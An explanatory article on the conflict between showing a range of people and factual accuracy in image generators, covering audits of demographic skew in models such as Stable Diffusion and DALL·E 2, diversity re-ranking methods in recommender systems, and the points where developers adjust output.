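# Representational diversity and factual accuracy in the output of generative models

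## What is the conflict between showing a range of people and getting the facts right?

Generative models produce new text, pictures or other media from a written request, or prompt. An image model has to fill in details the user never mentioned, so someone who types "a doctor" gets a person with a particular face, age, sex and skin colour. Researchers who count the results over many pictures usually find a narrow range of people. Several companies have therefore added a diversity layer, meaning any part of the product, other than the user's own words, that changes the mix of people shown. This layer can also make a picture inaccurate, as in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity or sex.

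Two aims are in play here. Representational diversity is the range of social groups, such as genders or ethnicities, among the people in a model's outputs. Factual fidelity is agreement between an output and the known facts about the people, place and time in the request. How far they pull against each other depends on the request, and four examples cover most of the ground:

- "a doctor"
- "a Black teacher in a classroom"
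- "a German soldier in 1943"
- "a signer of the US Declaration of Independence"

"A doctor" is an open request because neither the wording nor the subject limits who the person may be. The other three are constrained requests because their wording or subject limits which traits are correct. The teacher is limited by the wording. The request for a signer doesn't mention race or sex, but all fifty-six signers were white men. The limit on the soldier is slightly looser because, although nearly all German soldiers in 1943 were white men, the army also raised units of Indian, Arab and Central Asian volunteers. An Indian man in that uniform is therefore rare but possible.

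A request can also be open in one trait and constrained in another. "A Black teacher" fixes ethnicity and leaves sex and age free.

Over-diversification is the error of adding variation that the request or the facts rule out, such as a Black woman signing the Declaration of Independence. The opposite error, under-diversification, is showing a narrower range of people than an open request allows, such as a hundred doctors who are all white men.

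### How a request becomes a picture

Developers train an image model on a very large collection of captioned pictures. In diffusion, the dominant design of the early 2020s, training adds random noise to each picture step by step, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each round of noise removal moves the image towards something that fits the embedding. Repeating a prompt such as "a doctor" produces a new person each time because the starting noise is different.

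OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a newer design, in which image generation is built into the language model itself so that it can use what that model has learned. OpenAI calls this design autoregressive, in contrast to its earlier diffusion model DALL·E. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it.

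The skew in a model's output comes from what it has learned about which pictures tend to go with which words. Suppose 70% of the doctors in the captioned training images are men. A model that reproduced the data would draw men 70% of the time, but one that always drew the most likely doctor would exaggerate the imbalance and draw only men.

In principle, diffusion models should reflect their training data fairly faithfully. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) notes that the training objective favours covering all the variety in the data, including rare cases, but it also lists several places where skew can enter a finished system. The training pictures come from the web. Developers then filter them with other models, and OpenAI observed that filtering explicit images out of DALL·E 2's training data amplified bias. Many systems also rely on CLIP, a model that matches pictures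 to text and has well-documented associations of its own. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts, and traced the gender disparity to the text embedding, which is computed before any picture is generated. The pattern held across three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, although those versions did not all use the same text encoder.

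### What the early audits measured

The first large measurements were made in 2022 and 2023, on models that are now old. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten descriptors, such as "an attractive person", or one of ten occupations. They generated 100 images for each prompt. For the occupations, they compared the apparent sex and race of the faces with US labour statistics.

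The images exaggerated real imbalances in the workforce. About 99% of the software developers in them were counted as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was counted as female, though only a slight majority of real flight attendants were women. In the US workforce, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but the model made most cooks non-white and most chefs white. Exaggeration alone can't explain this reversal, which Bianchi and colleagues attribute to prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

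The study assigned race crudely. It used CLIP to find which of three average faces (white, Black or Asian) each image most resembled, so people outside those categories were still assigned to one of them.

Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid assigning labels to invented people. They generated 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts that combined terms for gender and ethnicity, then sorted the portraits into 24 clusters by visual resemblance. Next, they used three systems to generate portraits for 146 professions and checked which cluster each portrait fell into. About 40% fell into a single cluster whose source prompts mostly described white men.

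To compare the systems with the workforce, the researchers ranked the professions by the share of their workers who are women and divided the ranking into fifths. The last three columns give the percentage of images in clusters associated with the word "woman".

| Professions, by share of women | US workforce, % women | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
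| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in professions dominated by one gender, but fell short in those where men and women hold the jobs in similar numbers. DALL·E 2 fell short in every group. These gaps are approximate, because a cluster associated with "woman" isn't an exact count of women, but a cruder check also found too few women. When Luccioni and colleagues had another model caption the pictures, 38%, 33% and 20% of the captions that mentioned gender referred to women, in the order of the table, while the real professions were 47% women. Black people were also underrepresented. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22% of the real workforce was Black, but between 4.5% and 17% of the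 images fell into clusters associated with Black people.

### Whether the skew has gone away

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, using four generations of Stable Diffusion and five neutral phrasings. An automatic classifier labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The share was 77% in the oldest version, rose to 81% in SDXL, and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of US scientists under the broad official category, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in these images.

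Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Bianchi and colleagues got only women for "housekeeper", while Gupta and Brown got 80% to 92% men for "cleaner" and a majority of men across the ten occupations they chose as traditionally female. The choice of word probably explains part of the difference, and the classifier may explain more. One of the two researchers checked the classifier's labels by hand on 50 images and agreed with 48, which is reassuring, but the sample was small. The results differ again in *BiasIG* (2026), which tested eight open models, including SDXL, and found the newer ones fairly balanced by sex but still poor on racial diversity. Prompt language also had an effect in *BAFIS* (2026), where German prompts gave less gender skew than English ones in most job categories, but more ethnic skew.

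The best recent evidence on commercial systems, which are the ones most people use, comes from Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). In early 2026 he generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that specified only a human subject: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". A classifier labelled 96% of the faces white, and it labelled none of the faces in Gemini's 1,600 images Black. Gemini produced 94% women, while GPT produced 71% men. Balestri suggests that Gemini's lean towards women may be an overcorrection of an older male skew, but he tested both systems from the outside and has no direct evidence of the cause.

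The claim that image models always default to men is out of date, while the claim that they default to white faces seems to hold up better. There is little evidence on how the newest products depict "a doctor". Gupta and Brown tested an OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, on five occupations and got 68.5% men, but from only 100 images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a later product, gives detailed rates for blocked sexual and violent content but no figures on the range of people shown.

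### Why one picture can't settle the question

All of these studies count hundreds or thousands of images, which is necessary because diversity is a property of a set. A single picture of a male doctor is consistent with a system that draws men and women equally often. Such a system would produce four male doctors in a row one time in sixteen, so that result is only weak evidence of bias. It would produce ten in a row about one time in a thousand, which is reasonable grounds for suspicion. A system that draws men three times out of four will still show a woman doctor to one user in four, who may conclude that the system is balanced. Even with 100 images of one occupation, Gupta and Brown put the margin of error at nearly ten percentage points either way.

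Small samples may already have misled people in this field. Bianchi and colleagues looked at the first page of DALL·E results for each prompt and judged that its pictures of occupations covered a range of skin tones and both sexes. Luccioni and colleagues examined far more images and found DALL·E 2 the most skewed of their three systems. Sample size may not fully explain the difference, since Luccioni and colleagues used the model through its API and could not tell what adjustments OpenAI applied there.

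A large sample doesn't help if it relies on one phrasing of the prompt. In Balestri's audit, GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% of the time for "someone". Pooling results can also hide differences between systems. The two systems in the audit together produced 61.5% women, which isn't representative of either.

A single image is enough to show a factual error. A picture of a woman signing the Declaration of Independence is wrong whatever the other pictures look like. The German soldier is again a less clear-cut case, since one picture of an Indian volunteer could be accurate, but a set made up mostly of such volunteers would badly misrepresent the army. Anyone can therefore prove over-diversification with a screenshot, while individual users can't see under-diversification, which shows up only when somebody counts who appears across many images.

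### Which requests create a conflict

Most open requests involve no conflict. Doctors of both sexes and every ethnicity exist, so a system can vary both in pictures of "a doctor" without making any of them false. People can still disagree about the right proportions, since equal shares, the workforce of one country and the population of the world would each give a different mix. That is a disagreement about what to aim for, and it doesn't make any single image inaccurate. The proportions become a factual matter only if the user asks for them to match real figures. According to Gupta and Brown's labour figures, women make up 4% of US construction workers, so a half-female crew would be a false answer to a request for a statistically typical one.

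The conflict begins when the request or its subject fixes a trait and the system varies that trait anyway. Raghavan (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's account of the Gemini episode. He wrote that users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may well want a range of people, while those who specify a type of person, such as a Black teacher, or a historical or cultural setting should get what they asked for. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) add traits fixed by an institution's rules, as with a pope.

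A model with no diversity layer can also get constrained requests wrong. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", most of the faces had darker skin, because the association between poverty and Blackness outweighed the word "white". An unadjusted model would probably do well on a signer of the US Declaration of Independence, but partly by luck, since its tendency to draw white men matches the historical record. That tendency wouldn't help with the signers of Haiti's 1804 declaration of independence, most of whom were Black or of mixed race.

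Given the prompt "a Black teacher in a classroom", a model may depict a white teacher, either by default or because an adjustment varies ethnicity without regard to the wording. A correct set of outputs would show only Black teachers but include men and women of different ages, so the system has to handle each trait separately and vary only those the prompt leaves open.

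## How do recommender systems add diversity to a list, and what does it cost?

Search engines and recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, produced narrow results long before image generators did. A system that ranks items only by how well each one fits the user tends to fill the top of the list with very similar items. Someone who has bought several Hermann Hesse novels may get five more, all sensible suggestions, but nothing that reflects their interest in travel or history. The standard remedies are simple enough to work out by hand, and researchers have been measuring their drawbacks since the late 1990s.

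### Scoring and re-ranking

Most recommender systems work in two stages. A model first scores every item for relevance, which is an estimate of how well the item fits the query or the user's past choices. In the second stage, called re-ranking, another program picks a shorter list from the best-scoring items with a further aim, such as variety.

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers on one family of re-rankers in their survey *Calibrated Recommendations* and found that the scoring model most often passes 100 candidates to the re-ranker. A small pool of highly relevant candidates limits how much relevance the list can lose, but also leaves the re-ranker less variety to choose from.

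Re-ranking works on top of any scoring model and needs no retraining. It can also account for the variety of the whole list, which a model that scores items one at a time can't do. Most re-rankers have a trade-off weight, λ, between 0 and 1. At 0 the re-ranker keeps the original relevance order, and at 1 it ignores relevance.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known re-ranking rule is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced for text search in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (1998). A companion paper by the two researchers, *Summarization*, describes a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters. The top result and more than thirty after it are about the crash of TWA 800 near Long Island. All of them are relevant, but the reporter may give up before reaching a second disaster.

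MMR builds the list one item at a time. The most relevant item goes first. For each later place, the program computes this score for every remaining candidate and takes the highest:

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

The original papers attach λ to relevance instead of diversity, so a value of 0.7 there is 0.3 here.

Suppose someone searches a photo library for "doctor". The top result, photo A, shows a man in a white coat. The relevance and similarity figures below are invented.

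| Candidate for second place | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: the same man, a moment later | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| C: a woman examining a patient | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| D: an empty hospital corridor | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.3, photo B scores 0.7 × 0.90 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.36. Photo C is slightly less relevant but much less like A, so it takes second place. B comes third because it still scores higher than the corridor, so the rule moves near-copies down the list without excluding them.

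At λ = 0.7, the picture of the empty corridor ranks second in a search for doctors, even though it contains no doctor. The formula doesn't prevent this, because a large enough difference from the pictures already chosen can always outweigh a lack of relevance. Carbonell and Goldstein's design guards against it with a relevance threshold in the first stage, so documents below the threshold never reach the re-ranker.

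Goldstein and Carbonell applied the rule to twenty Reuters articles about Brazil's foreign debt. Giving diversity a weight of 0.3 moved an exact duplicate of another article from ninth place to nineteenth. A relevant article with new information rose from last place to sixteenth at that weight, and to ninth at a weight of 0.7.

Goldstein and Carbonell also asked five undergraduates to carry out search tasks with and without MMR. Four chose MMR for the final task. Five people are too few to establish much, but the students said they liked the varied list for finding a topic and the plain relevance list for exploring it in detail. One said he would use them in that order. The right value of λ therefore depends on what the user is doing, so Goldstein and Carbonell wanted users to set it themselves.

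Carbonell and Goldstein also tested whether the variety lowered relevance. They used MMR to pick sentences for summaries of news articles, and compared the picks with sentences that human assessors had marked as relevant. They found no statistically significant difference in precision between diversity weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The comparison covered at most 23 articles, so they could have missed a modest loss.

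### What readers thought of more varied lists

*Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) reported the first large test with real users. The researchers worked with BookCrossing, a community of people who swap books, and took each book's subject from Amazon's catalogue. Their re-ranker turns a list of fifty books into a list of ten. For each place after the first, it ranks the remaining books by how much their topics differ from those already chosen, then combines that ranking with the original one. A diversification factor, which serves the same purpose as λ, sets how much weight each ranking gets.

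They applied it to two common scoring methods. User-based filtering finds people whose ratings resemble yours and suggests what they liked. Item-based filtering looks for books similar to the ones you liked, counting two books as similar if the same people tend to rate them the same way. The researchers expected item-based lists to be more repetitive.

The first test was offline, so it needed no new users. In this kind of test, the researcher hides part of each person's history, generates recommendations from the rest and counts how many hidden items appear in them. Precision is the share of recommended items that were hidden, and recall is the share of hidden items that were recommended. Both fell as the diversification factor rose, most steeply between 20% and 40%, and they fell further for item-based lists.

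An offline test of this kind counts a book as a miss if the reader never picked it up, even if that reader would have loved it. So Ziegler and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 2,125 BookCrossing members. Each member received one list of ten books, made by one of the two methods at one of six levels of diversification, and rated the individual books and then the list as a whole.

Ratings of single books generally fell as variety increased, in line with the offline results. But for item-based lists, satisfaction with the whole list rose until the diversification factor reached 40%, then declined, and by 90% it was below its starting point. For user-based lists, diversification made no measurable difference to satisfaction with the whole list.

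The evidence for this well-known peak is limited, because it was significant only at the 10% level, while the researchers used 5% for most of their other comparisons. A separate analysis supports the general idea. Across all the lists, readers' satisfaction depended on both the quality of the individual books and how much of their reading interests the list seemed to cover. Together, these two factors explained about 30% of the variation in satisfaction.

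The benefit also required very little change to the list. Up to a factor of 40%, the re-ranker replaced, on average, at most three books out of ten. Beyond a certain point, readers seemed not to notice extra variety, though they could still notice that the books suited them less.

### Calibration

MMR and topic diversification both reward difference, but neither sets how much of each kind of item the list should contain. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, proposes matching these proportions to what the user has watched. If a user's viewing history is 70% drama and 30% comedy, about 70% of the recommended films should be dramas and 30% comedies. Steck calls such a list calibrated.

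A system trained for accuracy usually won't produce such a list. Suppose its only information about this user is the 70/30 split. If it always predicts drama, it is right 70% of the time. If it predicts drama and comedy in the user's own proportions, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Predicting drama every time therefore maximizes accuracy, but it removes comedy from the list. An image model that always draws the most likely doctor exaggerates the share of men for the same reason.

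Using data about individual films doesn't necessarily make the list more diverse. In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Steck found that the most popular romance film was 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. A user who prefers one genre to another by 70 to 30 is 2.33 times as likely to choose from it. If the same popularity ratio holds, the tenth film from the favourite genre is still more likely to be watched than the top film from the other, because 2.33 is more than 2.1, so the favourite genre fills all ten places.

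Steck's re-ranker chooses the list that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1 − λ) × (sum of the relevance scores in the list) − λ × (divergence of the list from the target)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If p is a genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list, the program computes p × ln(p / q) for each genre and adds up the results. The total, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, is zero when the proportions match and grows as they move apart.

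A list with no comedies at all causes a problem, because q is then zero and the formula divides by it. Steck avoids this by mixing a little of the target into the list's proportions before comparing them:

smoothed q = (1 − α) × q + α × p, with α = 0.01

For a history of 70% drama and 30% comedy, a list of ten dramas has unsmoothed shares of 1 and 0. Smoothing turns them into 0.99 + 0.007 = 0.997 for drama and 0.003 for comedy. The divergence is then:

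0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.003) = −0.248 + 1.382 ≈ 1.13 nats

A list of seven dramas and three comedies matches the target exactly. Smoothing leaves its shares at 0.7 and 0.3, both logarithms are zero, and so is the divergence. The other mixtures give these values:

| Dramas : comedies | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 1.134 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.149 |
| 8 : 2 | 0.028 |
| 7 : 3 | 0 |
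| 6 : 4 | 0.021 |
| 5 : 5 | 0.081 |

The measure penalizes a missing genre far more than an underrepresented one. The first comedy removes 87% of the divergence, and the next two remove the rest. The measure also slightly favours balance, because it penalizes one comedy too many less than one too few. The figure for the all-drama list depends heavily on the smoothing. With α = 0.001, it would be about 1.82 nats for the same list.

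The shape of this curve explains why a re-ranker reaches the target only at a high λ. Suppose every drama has a relevance score of 0.8 and every comedy 0.7, so each swap lowers relevance by 0.1. The first comedy enters the list once λ passes about 0.09, the second at 0.45 and the third at 0.78. These thresholds depend on the scale of the relevance scores, so a λ of 0.5 doesn't mean that relevance and calibration count equally, and a good value for one system may not suit another.

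Steck's program adds one film at a time, always the one that improves the total most, much as MMR does, because finding the best list would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. For a closely related version of the objective, adding films this way guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable value.

Steck tested the method on MovieLens, using recall to measure accuracy.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
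|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

At λ = 0.2, the divergence of the ten-film list falls by almost a third with no loss of recall. At 0.5, it falls by 60% while recall drops by 5%. At 0.99, the default in most of Steck's experiments, the ten-film list loses more than half its recall, but the fifty-film list loses only a tenth because a long list has room for minor interests without pushing out the best suggestions. Steck suggests raising λ gradually down the list, so that the top stays close to the original ranking and the minor interests appear further down.

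### Calibration is not maximum variety

With two genres, the most varied list of ten has five dramas and five comedies. In a larger catalogue, it would also include documentaries, westerns and children's films, which a calibrated list leaves out because this user has never watched them. For someone who has only watched horror, calibration produces a list of only horror, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that such a user can end up with less variety than before calibration.

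Steck offers a way to mix the two aims. Before re-ranking, the program blends the user's own proportions with a general distribution, such as equal shares for every genre or the average over all users:

new target = β × general distribution + (1 − β) × user's history

If the general distribution gives three genres equal shares and β = 0.3, the history of 70% drama, 30% comedy and no documentaries becomes a target of 59% drama, 31% comedy and 10% documentaries. The user now gets about one documentary in a list of ten.

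The same distinction applies to pictures of people, where showing equal numbers of women and men and matching a real workforce can require opposite changes. If women hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation and appear in 60% of the pictures, moving to equal numbers increases variety, while moving to 80% reduces it. To use a calibration formula, the designer must at least specify the target.

### Does variety have to cost accuracy?

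Steck expected calibration to reduce accuracy, and in that experiment it did. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that much of the conflict between accuracy and diversity comes from how researchers measure accuracy, though many people in the field treat the conflict as unavoidable.

Standard measures count every good item in the list, as if the user would consume all of them, but users usually consume only one or two. Someone choosing a film for the evening needs only one good film in a list of ten. Peng and colleagues call this limit a consumption constraint and show that it changes which list is best.

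In this model, the user wants exactly one type of item, and the system has only the probability of each type. Items of that type vary in value, and the system can't predict which ones are good. All other items are worth nothing to the user. For example, there might be a 70% chance that the user wants drama and a 30% chance that they want comedy. The values of films of the right type might follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which means that most are modest and a few are very high.

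If the system scores a list by the total value of its ten films, a list of only dramas scores higher than a mixed one. Ten dramas score 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, while seven dramas and three comedies score 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8.

The result changes if only the best film on the list counts. The best of several exponential draws has an average value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, with one term for each draw. That gives 2.93 for ten films, 2.59 for seven and 1.83 for three. Ten dramas are now worth 0.7 × 2.93 = 2.05, and the mixed list is worth 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83 = 2.37. No other split of ten films does better. An eighth drama would add very little to the expected value of the best drama, while the first few comedies give the user something to watch on an evening when they want a comedy. The calculation produces Steck's proportions without including any preference for variety.

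The exact proportions depend on how much the value of the films varies. As lists grow long, Peng and colleagues prove that the best mixture for a 70/30 user can fall on either side of 70/30:

| How the values of suitable films are spread | Best drama : comedy split |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of possible values, such as good or bad | 50 : 50 |
| Evenly between a minimum and a maximum | 60 : 40 |
| Exponentially, with a few very good films | 70 : 30 |
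| With rare, enormous hits (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2) | 84 : 16 |

When values have a ceiling, a few dramas come close to it, so the remaining places are better given to comedies, but when rare hits are worth a great deal, it is better to keep looking for one in the likelier genre. In another version of the model, the best list gives extra space to the type whose items are least likely to satisfy the user. Peng and colleagues compare this to supermarkets, which give ice cream far more room than milk although fewer customers buy it.

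This model is deliberately simple, and the researchers don't conclude that a uniform list is right whenever people consume everything. It carries over naturally to a user who wants one picture of a doctor and gets four, since variety among the four raises the chance that one of them will do. But this argument for variety depends on uncertainty about what the user wants, so it doesn't apply when the request removes that uncertainty. If there is no chance that the user wants a comedy, the best list contains none. Likewise, if the user asks for a Black teacher, the argument gives no reason to vary the teacher's ethnicity. The model also leaves out the interests of the people depicted, which are the usual reason for diversifying pictures of people.

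Experiments since 2018 support a weaker version of the claim, in which the tradeoff appears in some systems but not others. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020) applied Steck's approach to popularity instead of genre in *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration*. Recommenders tend to suggest popular items even to people who like obscure ones. In one MovieLens data set, 111 films received about a fifth of all ratings but made up almost all of an item-based recommender's suggestions. The researchers sorted items into popular, middling and obscure, then re-ranked each user's list to match that user's own mix of the three.

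On MovieLens, a λ of 0.2 lowered precision by about 0.001 from its starting value of 0.22 and improved every measure of popularity bias. A λ of 0.9 lowered precision by about 0.03, or roughly a seventh. On data from the music service Last.fm, precision rose very slightly and stayed above its starting level even at the highest λ. Abdollahpouri and colleagues think the results differ because the original Last.fm lists already included a much wider range of albums, which gave the re-ranker more good alternatives to promote.

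The re-ranker did little to promote the most obscure items because the hundred candidates it received included hardly any. A pool of 500 candidates included more of them but lowered precision. The precision lost for a given amount of variety therefore depends largely on which candidates the first stage supplies.

*Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Steck's loss of precision with later work that found a gain in accuracy. The later experiments built the target from users' actual ratings, while Steck had reduced each rating to liked or not. A better estimate of what the user wants can apparently improve both sides of the trade-off, although this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

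Most of this evidence still comes from offline tests. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that 88% of the papers on calibration relied on them, while only four reported user studies and one reported a test in a live service. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) described that live test, in which some users received popularity-calibrated recommendations and others the usual ones. The calibrated lists promoted less popular items without reducing the rate at which people clicked. A single trial of a few weeks is too little to generalise from, but the result fits Peng and colleagues' suspicion that offline scores overstate the loss from adding diversity.

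The most relevant user study in the survey is an online experiment by Alves and colleagues with 500 people. They re-ranked film recommendations to give more exposure to low-budget films and films that weren't already hits. With suitable settings, this changed what people chose without lowering their opinion of the recommendations. Participants noticed that the lists had become fairer only when the system told them.

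Nearly all of these studies report one figure for all users, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that a method that makes lists no worse on average may still make them worse for some people. The same could happen in image generation, where a small average loss might consist of no loss on most requests and a serious loss on a few.

### When the items are people

In a film list, the categories are genres and the target comes from the viewer's own history. In a list of people, the categories are gender, age or skin colour, and somebody has to choose the target on other grounds.

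LinkedIn had to make that choice for its recruiter search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, based the target on the members who meet a recruiter's criteria. If 40% of those members are women, about 40% of the top results should be women, no matter how far down the list the recruiter reads.

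Their simplest method uses counts instead of the weighted penalty used by MMR and Steck. At each position in the list, the program multiplies the position number by a group's target share, then rounds down to get the minimum number of people from that group up to that point and rounds up to get the maximum. With a 40% target for women, the top five must include at least two women and the top ten at least four. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining member gets the next place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

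In a live test at LinkedIn, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the company saw no significant change in its business measures. It then extended the system to all users of its recruiter product. The lack of a significant change makes sense if many candidates near the top have similar scores, since swapping two equally good candidates doesn't make the list less useful to a recruiter.

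A target based on the people who meet the search criteria has an advantage over one fixed proportion because it adapts to each request. Its weakness is that if women are scarce among those people, they will also be scarce in the results. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach raise the same concern about job platforms, where calibration could reduce a bias or preserve it.

Re-ranking photographs also requires specifying which differences count. Ordinary MMR would treat a new background or camera angle as variety, so it could fill a page of doctors with white men in different rooms. Karako and Manggala (2018), in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*, changed the similarity part of the formula. They computed a numerical representation of each demographic group from a set of labelled pictures, and used these representations to choose the next image. On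 a collection of stock photos, their version added demographic variety with higher precision than ordinary MMR, and it needed only a small number of labelled pictures. The higher precision is plausible, since a rule that varies only the people is less likely to select irrelevant images, such as an empty corridor.

Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) gave these differences separate names in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*. Heterogeneity is variety of any kind, so the twelve rooms would count. Diversity is variety in characteristics tied to social power, such as gender and race, measured against a target distribution. Inclusion is how well a set of results serves a particular user. If a woman searches for pictures of hairstyles, the results might show people of many ethnicities but no one with hair like hers, which would make them diverse but not inclusive for her. Experiments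 with human participants gave some support to these measures, but people using them still have to choose the target distribution.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has described the most complete system of this kind in regular use. In *Representation Online Matters*, Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023) explain how the company increased the range of skin tones in beauty and fashion results. The system first decides whether a request should trigger diversification, then makes sure that the candidate pool contains a range of skin tones, and finally balances variety against usefulness in the ranking.

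The work on the candidate pool addresses the shortage that Abdollahpouri and colleagues ran into, where a re-ranker couldn't promote items it never received. For the ranking, Pinterest moved from simple re-rankers that handle items one at a time to determinantal point processes, which score a whole set at once. In the basic form, a pair of items with relevance r₁ and r₂ and similarity s scores r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²). Two identical items score zero, however relevant they are, because their similarity is 1. With the doctor photos from earlier, A and C score 0.53, while A and the near-copy B score 0.14. The pair with the empty corridor also scores 0.14, because low relevance lowers the product too.

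Silva and colleagues tested the system in search, in related products and in the feed that new users see. Skin-tone diversity rose significantly, and measures of usefulness stayed level or improved. These figures come from the company that runs the product, and they cover subjects where users have good reason to want variety, since make-up that suits one skin tone may not suit another. The same treatment might make other searches less useful.

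The trigger is therefore an important part of the design. Pinterest applied diversification to beauty and fashion, where a range of skin tones is nearly always a reasonable answer. In a search for a named person, there would be nothing to diversify. A mistake by the trigger would also do limited harm. Pinterest's re-ranker can put an unsuitable photograph too high on the page, and LinkedIn's can put a weaker candidate above a stronger one, but both order photographs or candidates that already exist, whereas an image generator can make a picture of a person who never existed.

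## Where do image generators add diversity?

Because an image generator makes each picture from scratch, its developers can change the mix of people at several points, some long before anyone types a request. The table shows how a product handles a request such as "a doctor". The middle column matters most for accuracy, because an adjustment that ignores the request applies to open and constrained requests alike.

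| Point of intervention | Information it uses | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures and captions, since no request exists yet | Nothing in any single picture |
| Fine-tuning | Practice prompts that the developer chose | Nothing, unless the earlier model is still available for comparison |
| Hidden instructions | The kinds of request the developer foresaw | The instructions, if the chatbot can be made to repeat them |
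| Prompt rewriting | The user's full request, and often the conversation around it | The new wording, if the product displays it |
| Guidance during generation | The prompt, or just one listed word in it | Nothing in the wording, because the prompt stays the same |
| Selection among images | The prompt and the candidate pictures | Nothing, because the rejected pictures never appear |

### Training data and fine-tuning

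OpenAI's filters for sexual and violent pictures removed more images of women than of men from DALL·E 2's training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company measured and corrected this. For the prompt "a ceo", a test model trained on the full data produced more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. The filters also cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%.

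To correct the imbalance that filtering caused, OpenAI gave some pictures more weight in training. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, but counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the full collection rather than the filtered one. A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the full collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

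This correction undid the filter's effect but not the original skew of the web pictures. Even balanced data might not produce balanced output. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) compared 1.8 million training images of people at work with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gender skew was stronger in the generated pictures for 56% of occupations, about the same for 22% and weaker for the other 22%. The generated pictures of teachers were skewed even though the training images were almost evenly split.

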